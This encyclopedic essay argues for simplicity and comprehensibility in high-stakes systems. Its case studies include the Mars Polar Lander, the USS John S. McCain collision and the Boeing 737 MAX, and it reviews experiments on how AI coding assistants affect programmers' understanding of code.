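# Simplicity and comprehensibility as design goals for high-stakes systems, including those that use AI

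## The argument for simple, well-understood systems

Many engineers, regulators and strategists recommend keeping high-stakes systems simple enough for the people responsible for them to understand, even where a more elaborate design would do more or run faster. High-stakes systems are those whose failure or misbehaviour could kill people, ruin a large area or bring down an institution on which a society depends. Examples include nuclear power stations, flight controls, missile early-warning networks and interbank payment systems. The recommendation is contested because extra complexity usually brings benefits, such as efficiency, new functions or sometimes protection against a fault. Machine learning has intensified the dispute, since a component that nobody fully understands can perform better than a fully understood one.

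### Terms

Complexity here means how many parts a system has, how varied they are and, above all, how much they depend on one another. A simple system has few dependencies, so an engineer can consider each part on its own. Comprehensibility depends on the person as well as the system. It means how well a specified person, with realistic time and training, can predict and explain what the system will do. Ease of use means how little effort or learning a particular user needs. A lift, for example, is easy to use even though few passengers could explain how its brakes work.

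Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires for a given time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2016) counts confusing the two among the most pervasive mistakes in engineering. A chemical plant that dependably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area is reliable but unsafe. An operator who ignores the written procedure because following it would cause an accident is technically unreliable but safe. Sometimes increasing one property reduces the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and so does more damage.

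Before a high-stakes system goes into service, someone has to accept, on the basis of evidence and argument, that it is safe enough. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines assurance as justified confidence that a system has the dependability it needs. Assurance usually takes the form of an assurance case, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that some claim about the system is true. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data, not from instructions a programmer wrote. An inspector can read the code that runs the component but cannot tell from that code why it takes one image for a pedestrian and another for a shadow.

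### Where the idea came from

The best-known wording of the argument is "Simplicity is prerequisite for reliability", a line attributed to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The usual source given is his June 1975 memo *How do we tell truths that might hurt?*, a list of unwelcome facts about computing. The attribution is shaky, because a University of Virginia transcription marks the line as a handwritten annotation, and a contributor to a Wikiquote discussion, reposted as *Talk:Edsger W. Dijkstra* (2010), could not find it in the archive's copy of the memo. The contributor credited the British computer scientist Tony Hoare instead, partly because Dijkstra recalls in another manuscript that Hoare told a 1975 conference on software reliability much the same thing. Dijkstra certainly held the view, though. In *By way of introduction* (1989), he wrote that the only effective way to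 win against complexity is to keep it out of the design, and complained that "complexity sells much better".

*The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980) is the fullest early statement of the argument. Hoare gave it as a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and much of it is about programming languages that committees had overloaded with features. It describes two ways to design software. The first, which is far harder, is to make a program simple enough for a reader to see that nothing is wrong with it. The second is to make it "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies". Hoare was criticising Ada, a language that the US Department of Defense was sponsoring, and ended the lecture with an appeal not to use Ada in its existing state in nuclear power stations, cruise missiles or early-warning systems.

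In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight design principles for the mechanisms that keep unauthorised people away from data. The first is "economy of mechanism", which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They argued that a flaw that opens an unwanted path to data goes unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. Finding such a flaw requires line-by-line inspection, which is practical only when the design is small.

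The American computer scientist Frederick Brooks identified a limit to simplification in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. Essential complexity belongs to the task. A payroll program, for example, has to follow the tax code, however untidy it is. Accidental complexity comes from the way people build the system, such as the bits and registers that a programmer working in machine language has to keep track of. Better tools can remove only accidental complexity. Brooks also took a milder view of Ada. He called it over-rich but thought programmers could cope by working in a subset of it.

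Dijkstra and Hoare linked simplicity to reliability, but the argument for simple high-stakes systems must also link it to safety. Leveson distinguishes the two properties, and a simple system that reliably does something dangerous is no improvement. Simplicity helps with safety because designers can foresee how the parts of a simple system will affect one another, including in harmful ways.

### The premises

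Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The more the parts of a system depend on one another, the more ways the system can fail, and the smaller the share of those ways that its designers foresee.
2. People can vouch for, operate and repair only what they understand.
3. Designers can remove much complexity without losing the function that matters.
4. Learned components add complexity that people understand poorly.

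Therefore simplicity and comprehensibility should be design goals for high-stakes systems.

**Premise 1** rests partly on arithmetic. If a system has 100 independent parts, each with two possible states, an engineer has 200 cases to check. If the state of any part can alter what any other part does, the engineer has to check every combination of states, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ of these (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), far more than any test programme can cover. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Brooks argued that software is closer to the second, because no two of its parts are alike, most of them interact, and the complexity of the whole grows much faster than its size. Breaking up the dependencies between parts makes checking possible. Hoare quotes an early talk by Alan Turing that compares checking a program to checking a long addition. A checker who sees only the final total must check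 the whole sum at one sitting, but one who also sees the column totals and carries can check one column at a time.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is an example of an unforeseen dependency. According to Leveson's book, the spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, which was not a fault in the legs. But the software was programmed to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so it shut off the engines and the craft fell to the surface. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have helped, because both met their specifications and the designers had not accounted for the effect of one on the other.

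The arithmetic counts possible failures, though, and most of them may never happen. Whether complex systems actually fail more often is an empirical question, and the usual starting point is the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The word "foresee" is also open to objection. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) re-examines disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and rejects the common view that they resulted from freak, unforeseeable interactions. It argues that people knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. Where that is true, making the organisation more honest would have helped more than simplifying the machine. But the paper accepts that accidents can happen even when every component works to specification, so its objection limits the scope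 of premise 1 without refuting it for cases like the lander.

The high-pressure steam engine is a good historical illustration of **Premise 2**. Leveson recounts that nineteenth-century engineers quickly learned a great deal about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion affected it. Boilers often exploded. Engineers added safety devices, but these did not work because their designers did not understand what went on inside the boiler.

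Hoare came to the premise through a failure of management. In the 1960s he was in charge of a suite of system software for the Elliott 503, a British computer. Fifteen programmers started work with a deadline eighteen months away. They missed that deadline and then another, and no one had planned how to use the machine's memory, which the company's own software already filled. When a new compiler finally ran, it processed two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the old one. The company abandoned the project, losing over thirty man-years of work. A senior manager concluded that the project had failed because Hoare had let his programmers do things he did not understand. Hoare thought this absurd at the time but later decided it was exactly right. From then on he let nothing go ahead unless he understood it himself, and within a year the group had recovered. This is a single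 case, told by Hoare himself, and other things changed too. Teams became smaller, and no feature could take more than three months. The software was also late rather than dangerous. Still, the case shows how a person can be formally responsible for a system and have no means of judging it.

*Understanding* (2026) warns that safety cases risk becoming disconnected from the understanding people need to approve systems responsibly, and that automating the production of safety cases could make this worse. Systems that are hard to understand are also harder to repair. In the Atlantic Council's *If software is making the world indecipherable*, Christopher Berardi, a US Air Force officer, describes recent military software projects as "beyond human comprehension", so large that no one can reliably secure them and engineers can only patch them after something goes wrong.

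However, premise 2 is too strong. People operate systems they do not fully understand, as they did with the space shuttle for thirty years. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle programme had over 3,000 waivers in force at any time, compared with just over 4,000 components in the most critical categories. Each waiver allowed flight despite a potential problem that engineers had not completely resolved. The paper argues that most high-risk systems would have to close down if operators had to resolve every uncertainty first. The loss of two shuttles and their crews gives the premise some support, but the defensible version is that the less people understand a system, the weaker their grounds for vouching for it and the worse their chances of repairing it in time.

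The best evidence for **premise 3** is the move from machine code to high-level programming languages. Brooks reports that most observers credited it with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, along with gains in reliability and comprehensibility, and the programs still did what they had done before. Outside programming, Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handovers between them, and keep enough distance between aircraft to correct a mistake before it matters. Dulac and colleagues hold that simpler designs with looser links "can usually achieve the same basic goals", though they offer this as engineering judgement and do not count cases.

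Brooks gives the main reason for caution. Once the accidental complexity of machine code had gone, the complexity that remained was smaller and harder to remove. Much of it comes from the institutions and other systems to which a program has to conform, so redesigning the program alone can't remove it. The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "the function that matters". In the air traffic example, keeping aircraft further apart uses the sky less fully, so someone has to decide that the lost capacity matters less than the safety margin.

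**Premise 4** combines two claims: that learned components are complex and that people understand them poorly. The second has wide support. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, notes that the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, lists developers' lack of understanding of how their models operate among the special difficulties of managing risk from general-purpose AI. The first is less obvious, because a single trained model can replace many hand-written rules and make the system look simpler on a block diagram. Kroll and colleagues answer that this appearance is misleading, because a large model packs a vast number of components, inputs and human choices into one box, where no one can inspect their interactions separately. A checker therefore has only the model's final output to examine.

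### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who accept all four premises still disagree about what simplicity, as a design goal, should override. They hold at least three positions.

The *priority view* is that simplicity comes before performance. If a function makes a high-stakes system hard to understand, designers should leave it out. Hoare comes close to this view, writing that "the price of reliability is the pursuit of the utmost simplicity" and demanding that designers accept limited objectives. But Hoare mainly wanted to give up features, not speed, and the compiler Hoare was proudest of was both small and fast. The programmer Richard Gabriel describes a more radical version, the "New Jersey" style of design, which grew up around the Unix operating system. *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* summarises this style as putting simplicity above consistency, completeness and even correctness.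 Those who want simplicity for the sake of safety cannot go that far, because an incorrect system may be dangerous.

Under the *justification view*, complexity is acceptable if its benefits justify it, and whoever wants to add it must show that they do. Dulac and colleagues hold something like this view. They list reducing unnecessary complexity among the most effective safety measures, but they acknowledge that engineers build tightly linked designs because these often do more and do it more efficiently. They treat the choice as a trade-off, and consider how much risk to accept for how much function to be partly a moral and political question that engineers cannot settle alone. This is the easiest of the positions to agree with and probably the hardest to enforce, because features are added one at a time, each for plausible reasons, while the problems come from how they interact. Hoare described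 this result in PL/I, an IBM-era language with features for every purpose, where a programmer could not be sure of any part of a program without checking that every other part had avoided the language's traps.

On the narrower *safety-core view*, only the part that guarantees safety has to be simple, and the rest can be as complex as its builders like. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is a precursor. They thought simplicity was good everywhere but insisted on it for protection mechanisms, because inspectors must be able to read those in full. The engineer Lui Sha gave the idea its modern form in 2001 with the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) describes in a survey of ways to supervise learned components. In this architecture, an unverified, high-performance component normally runs the system. A decision module monitors it and hands control to a simpler, verified component whenever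 the system nears the edge of its safe range.

This position allows the widest use of learned components, which explains much of its appeal. It also depends on a clear boundary between the simple core and the rest of the system. The core has to receive accurate information about danger early enough to act, and it has to have a safe action available. The Mars Polar Lander's software exactly followed a simple rule for shutting off the engines, but the signal it received was wrong.

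## Why simple is not the same as easy to use

Buyers and designers often call a product simple when they mean it is easy to use. But a designer can make a system easier to use by adding parts and dependencies that the user never sees, and those dependencies can matter a great deal when something goes wrong.

### Hickey's distinction

The best-known account of the difference is *Simple Made Easy*, a 2011 conference talk by Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure. Hickey starts with the origins of the words. "Simple" comes from roots meaning one fold or one braid, and its opposite, "complex", means braided together. "Easy" goes back to a Latin word for lying nearby, though Hickey admits that this derivation is partly speculative. A thing is simple, then, when its parts are not intertwined, and anyone can check this by examining it. Whether it is easy depends on the person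 using it. Hickey cannot read German, for example, but people who know the language can.

A system can have many parts and still be simple if each part can be changed without affecting the others. Hickey compares a castle made of Lego with a knitted one. A builder can replace one Lego brick without disturbing the rest, even if there are thousands, but every stitch in the knitted castle holds its neighbours in place.

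*Simple Made Easy* distinguishes three ways a tool can be near to someone: it can be at hand (already installed on their computer, for example), familiar, or within their mental capacity. Installing a tool makes it available and learning it makes it familiar, but a person's mental capacity hardly grows. An average juggler can keep three balls in the air and the best in the world perhaps nine or twelve, but nobody can manage a hundred. A programmer who wants to think about one part of a program also has to think about everything intertwined with it, so each extra dependency takes up some of a small and fairly fixed capacity and makes the program harder to understand, even for experts.

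Hickey proposes judging a programming tool by what it produces over years of use, including whether the finished program does what it should and whether people can find and fix its faults and change it when the requirements change. Programmers tend instead to judge tools by how pleasant they are to write with, and employers like familiar tools because they make programmers replaceable. Hickey also warns against relying on tests to make up for poor understanding. Every bug found in the field has passed all the tests, so someone has to reason about the program to find it. He claims that teams who pursue ease and ignore simplicity start fast and then slow down, and illustrates this with a graph he told the audience he had made up. The claim rests on his experience as a programmer, and the talk offers no measurements.

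John D. Cook, who writes about mathematics and software, finds the distinction useful but thinks simplicity is harder to define than Hickey suggests, because it also depends on context. Within programming languages, one construction can be called simpler than another fairly objectively because it does less. Elsewhere the comparison is less clear. Readers replying to Cook's post disagreed about how to measure simplicity. One proposed the McCabe measure, which counts the branches in a program, so ten lines of nested logic can score as more complex than a hundred lines without branches. Another objected that this measure penalizes loops, which often make a program easier to read.

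Cook is right that calling a system simple requires saying where its boundary lies and what counts as a part. A lift is a box with buttons if the boundary is the cabin wall. But once two engineers agree on the boundary, they can examine the system to find out whether changing one part alters another, and the answer doesn't depend on how familiar they are with the system. That is enough to compare the simplicity of two designs that do the same job.

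Since simplicity and ease vary separately, all four combinations exist.

| | Easy for its usual users | Hard for its usual users |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Fire sprinkler heads | Unix time |
| Complex | The civil calendar | Bridge controls of USS John S. McCain |

In an ordinary sprinkler system, each head has a glass bulb that bursts in the heat and releases water from that head alone, and the people in the room don't have to do anything. Many computers keep time by counting the seconds since the start of 1970. This count, called Unix time, is one of Cook's examples. It is a single running number, but few people could tell that 1,500,000,000 falls in July 2017. The calendar is more complicated, with months of unequal length, leap years and weeks that don't divide evenly into months or years, but people who grew up with it hardly notice. The destroyer's controls had many modes and dependencies,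 and the sailors who used them did not know how they worked.

### Where hidden complexity goes

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early graphical interfaces at Xerox and Apple, proposed the "law of conservation of complexity", which says that every application has some complexity that nobody can remove, so either the user or the people who build the software must deal with it. Tesler wanted the builders to take it on, because an extra week for one engineer is less time than an extra minute for each of a million users. The design theorist Don Norman took up the idea in *Living with Complexity* (2010), arguing that making a machine simpler to use makes its inner workings more complicated. An automatic gearbox, for example, spares the driver the clutch but adds hydraulics, sensors and control software. Norman does not object to this. He thinks people want capable products and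 dislike confusion.

Tesler's law is too strong if taken literally, since better tools can remove what Brooks called accidental complexity. It is more plausible for essential complexity. Hiding that complexity from the user leaves it to maintainers, inspectors and accident investigators, and the user may still have to deal with it when the machine does something unexpected. Who has to deal with it matters more in high-stakes systems than in consumer products.

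### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's crew controlled steering and engine power through touch screens, and could transfer either function between consoles on the bridge. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* describes this flexibility as the design's advantage and the risk of accidental transfers as its disadvantage.

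The following sequence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summary of its investigation, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), and the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

1. One sailor, the helmsman, was handling both steering and thrust. The commanding officer ordered a second sailor, at a console called the lee helm, to take over the thrust.
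2. While moving thrust to the lee helm, a sailor moved the steering there too, without meaning to. The crew had the steering system in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against such transfers.
3. The helmsman could no longer steer and reported a loss of steering. In fact the steering worked throughout, from the other console.
4. During the transfer, the sailors had also "un-ganged" the throttles, so that the port and starboard controls no longer moved together. The crew then ran the two sides at different settings, and the uneven thrust pushed the ship off course.
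5. A brief but large rudder movement to port, ordered from the backup steering position at the stern, added to the turn and helped bring the destroyer into the tanker's path.

About three minutes passed between the report of lost steering and the collision, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec.

The NTSB's explanation does not require any part of the steering system to have broken. The effect of touching the screen depended on which console controlled which function, which mode the system was in and whether the throttles were linked, and the crew had lost track of all this. A pair of physical levers makes much of that information visible. According to the NTSB's report, as quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose, physical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback" and make it easier to tell whether the propellers are turning at the same speed.

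However, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Its numbered findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, include that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely, but also that the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations, that training had not covered this basic task, and that the sailors on watch were acutely fatigued. The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain Collision* reports that the Navy's own inquiry mostly blamed training, seamanship and command culture. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy, none of which was to remove the touch screens. It asked for better instructions, training and rest, for use of the computer-assisted steering modes except in emergencies, and for accepted design principles in future upgrades.

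The Navy went further. USNI News, in *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles* (2019), reported that the fleet overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls when the Navy surveyed it after the accident, and that the first physical throttles were due in the summer of 2020. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding office, called the helm controls "overly complex" and an example of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". No Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a large say in it and had moved away from physical throttles in a wish to use new technology. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has since linked the accident to how the Navy develops and buys its software.)

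Better training might well have prevented the collision, so the case does not isolate the effect of complexity. But complexity and training are hard to separate here, because sailors have to learn and practise every extra mode and every possible transfer. A navy that adds these without extending the training in effect leaves the crew to cope with the complexity.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added complexity to the 737 MAX to keep it familiar. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat higher and further forward. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, the engines made the nose rise more readily and the control column feel lighter than on the older model. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down in those conditions, so that the handling would match. Boeing had a financial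 reason to keep the aircraft familiar. In its 2020 final report on the aircraft, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described Boeing's aim of sparing airlines simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

MCAS became dangerously dependent on one sensor as Boeing changed its design. At first it acted only if the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under high g-forces. Boeing later extended it to low-speed flight, dropped the g-force condition, and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. After that, a reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could set it off.

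On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the error to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Their manuals did not mention MCAS. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off the same software on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

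The bad reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots faced several apparent problems with one hidden source. In a September 2019 report, the NTSB noted that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to unwanted tail movement but had not simulated the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. As with the destroyer, investigators found other causes too. The Indonesian committee listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance and crew coordination. In its comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

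Still, the dependence on a single sensor is the clearest link between the two crashes, and pilots couldn't see it in normal flight, when the aircraft behaved as they expected. Boeing kept MCAS but made it compare both sensors and act only once per event. The added check made the system safer, so the number of parts would have been the wrong measure of simplicity here.

### Automation and practice

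In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a system that is easy to use in normal conditions can be so hard to use when something goes wrong. Designers often automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave operators the parts they could not automate. The remaining work is therefore mostly the hard cases, and operators have less practice when they face them because the machine now does the routine work that used to maintain their skill.

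Watching a machine is a poor substitute for running it. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot keep a close watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and rely on skills their successors will never have had the chance to learn. The plants that need human intervention least often may therefore need to spend the most on training.

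Strictly speaking, this argument is about practice. Operators of a simple machine will also get out of practice if it runs itself for years, and simulators can supply some of the missing experience. But complexity makes the loss of skill worse, because an operator who has forgotten the details of a simple machine is more likely to work them out again in time.

### Code written with AI help

A chat window connected to a language model is among the easiest interfaces to use, because the user types a request in ordinary language and needs no manual. But the model behind it has an enormous number of interacting learned parameters, and an AI agent adds files, tools and other programs that the model can operate by itself. Programmers have quickly taken advantage of this ease of use. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. The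 programmer says what they want, a model writes the code, and the programmer accepts it if it seems to work, without reading it line by line.

Under Hickey's test, whether people can later correct and change the code matters much more than how convenient it was to request. Bainbridge's argument also raises the worry that programmers who hand routine work to a model will be less able to step in when the model fails. Researchers have recently tested both concerns.

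In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers, two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where the study was done, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010) and fairly large, at about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished the tasks only slightly faster, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to catch a model's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them.

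How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well. Those who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Those who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But these groups were small, with four and seven members respectively. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been stronger programmers to begin with.

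A programmer can do badly on a general quiz and still understand the program they have just finished. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested that understanding directly. The 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java program themselves and produced another with a chatbot. They then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both programs and in a third they had never seen. They found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written themselves, 80% in the code they had produced with the chatbot and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Writing a program took them about 25 minutes alone and under 15 with the chatbot.

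People who used the chatbot understood its code partially, but clearly better than a stranger would. Memory may explain part of the gap between that and their understanding of their own code. Participants said they had remembered the original for 59% of the errors they found in their own code, compared with 34% for the chatbot's. They also checked the chatbot's code no more thoroughly than their own, despite the time they had saved, which is more worrying for a safety engineer. One participant described the attitude as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

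Agents, which edit the code themselves, seem to leave their users understanding less of it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game resembling noughts and crosses. One group used an agent. The other had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group built better games faster but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about its own code. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored higher than those who let them through automatically, though still below the chatbot group's average. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, they did about equally well. The agent group started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

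The students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower and still preferred the agent for future work, because it was quick and easy. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." People often choose ease even when they know they will understand less, so an organisation that needs its engineers to understand a system probably can't leave the choice to them.

Other experiments found no loss of comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. With the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, the students did the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without, a difference well within chance. Every student did the Copilot task second, when they already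 knew the application somewhat, which should if anything have raised the Copilot score. Oertel and colleagues cite another small experiment, with 21 participants, that found no major difference in comprehension. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students short pieces of Java to read. Comprehension was close to the maximum with and without AI, so the test could not have shown much of a difference. But while they had AI help, the students responded 11.2% more slowly to a vibrating signal, which is a standard sign of mental load. They did not report that the work felt any harder, so how easy a tool feels may be a poor guide even to the effort it takes.

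The best evidence on the other side concerns the code itself. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. New participants were then randomly given one of the resulting versions to develop further without AI. They took about the same time and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the earlier developer had used AI. This is close to Hickey's own test, and the AI-assisted code passed it, but the experiment covered only a single round of changes and took place in late 2024, before agents were common. Borg and colleagues name excess code and loss of understanding as risks still to be studied.

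AI can also improve understanding when its designers aim for that. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers using it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for programmers using an ordinary chatbot in their editor. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, in which 36.9% described taking on work that had previously been beyond them and some reported learning new skills. The survey did not test the abilities they described.

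The experiments suggest that people who have AI write their code tend to understand it less well than people who write it themselves, though how much less depends heavily on how they use the tool. The tasks were short, the programs were small, many of the participants were students, and the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Newer models make fewer mistakes and write far more code per request, so programmers have to step in less often, but on larger programs that they have read less of, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

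Her concern about later generations will take years to test, and the evidence so far is only a correlation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. Stronger signs were correlated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests that forbid AI. Perhaps these contestants use AI to practise more because they know they will have to perform without it, while others use it to practise less.

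## What has to be understood, and by whom

Premise 2 is that people can vouch for, operate and repair only what they understand. One difficulty is that "understand" means different things for different people. The engineer who designs an autopilot, the inspector who certifies it, the pilot who flies with it and the official who answers for it all need to understand it, but a diagram that helps one may be useless to another.

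### Four roles

| Person | What they need to be able to do | Usual time available |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Predict how a change to one part will affect the others | Months or years |
| Safety assessor | Judge whether the evidence covers every serious hazard | Weeks to years |
| Operator | Tell what state the system is in and what the next action will do | Seconds or minutes |
| Accountable official | Decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and justify the decision later | Days or weeks, then perhaps years of inquiry |

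Designers and assessors do different work, though they may study the same drawings. Sheard, Konrad and colleagues (2017), in *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance*, note that designers have years of experience in their field and tools for comparing possible designs. Certifiers receive a design and its test results, and must determine whether the designers overlooked a hazard.

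Operators can know much less about the system, but they need to know it immediately. The helmsman of the John S. McCain had about three minutes and needed to know which console controlled the steering. Reading the steering software's code would not have helped. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes a similar division in its machine learning guidance. It treats explanations for developers and for review after a flight as part of assurance, and explanations for use during operation as part of human factors.

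Officials rarely understand how the system works. They rely on designers and assessors, so they need to know enough to judge whether an assurance is well supported, which Hoare could not do on the Elliott project. They may also have to account for the system's decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many laws and institutions assume somebody can explain a decision, for example to a job applicant suing for discrimination or to a court martial.

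### Simple rules with unpredictable results

Knowing exactly how a system works does not guarantee being able to predict it. The logistic map, which the biologist Robert May made famous in 1976 as a model of animal populations, consists of one line:

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r is the growth rate. If r is 2, any starting population between 0 and 1 settles at 0.5. If r is 4, a population that starts at 0.200 goes to 0.640, 0.922, 0.289 and so on, reaching 0.148 after ten steps. One that starts at 0.201 follows almost the same path at first but reaches 0.989 after ten steps. On average, the gap between two nearby starting points doubles with each step until it is as large as the range allows. To forecast ten steps further, a forecaster therefore has to measure the starting population about a thousand times more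 precisely (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

An assessor might still be satisfied with this system. For any r between 0 and 4, a population that starts between 0 and 1 always stays there, and the proof takes a few lines. If harm begins only above 1, the assessor can vouch for the system without being able to predict next week's value, but an operator who has to act on that value needs to predict it.

Conversely, people can understand a very large system if its designers have divided it well. The 100 two-state parts from the arithmetic behind premise 1 had 2¹⁰⁰ combinations when any part could affect any other. Suppose the designers put them in ten isolated groups of ten, and each group signals to the others only whether it is working or has failed. An engineer can then check the 1,024 combinations inside each group separately, 10,240 in all, and then the 1,024 combinations of working and failed groups. The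 system still has 100 parts, but a test programme can cover the resulting 11,264 cases. If a group can affect others in some way the designers did not list, however, the groups are not isolated and these checks will miss cases that can occur.

Some standard definitions of complexity rule out these examples. SEBoK's *Complexity (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, gives two definitions, and both define complexity by how hard a system is to understand. Complex systems are then hard to understand by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. If complexity is defined by parts and dependencies instead, researchers can test whether it makes systems harder to understand.

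### When avionics become too complex to certify

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, how complex an aircraft's electronic systems can become before nobody can assure their safety. The team, led by Sarah Sheard, first tried measures of size such as lines of code, but could not connect them clearly to safety. It decided to measure the assessor's work instead. Every way in which a failure in one component can spread to another needs its own argument in the safety case, so the team counted those ways:

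complexity = sum over all modes, components and exit points of (failures that can leave × places they can reach)

A mode is a phase of operation, such as take-off or landing. An exit point is any output, such as a port or connector, through which a failure can affect something else.

Sheard's presentation *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance* (2017) works through a small example, a stepper motor system of the kind that can control engine thrust. The system has one mode, and each source of failure has one exit point leading to one place.

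| Source of failure | Where the failure can spread | Failures × places |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Motor system | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Controller | Data bus | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Data bus | Actuator | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Actuator | Motor | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Motor | Environment | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| **Total** | | **16** |

An assessor therefore has 16 cases to consider. If the data bus also fed a second actuator, the entry for the bus would double to 6, and the new actuator would add its own failures.

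To turn such scores into a limit, the team estimated how much reviewing the FAA can do. The agency put 200,000 staff hours, or 100 staff-years, into certifying the Boeing 787 over eight years, and the team assumed that half of that time, 50 staff-years, went to avionics. From timed readings of small safety cases and typical speeds for inspecting code, the team estimated that a system scoring 1,000 takes between 2.4 and 7.8 staff-years to review. In 50 staff-years, the FAA could therefore review a system scoring about 6,400 at the slow rate or 21,000 at the fast one. The team tentatively advised the FAA to regard systems below 6,400 as assurable, those above 21,000 as too complex, and those in between as borderline.

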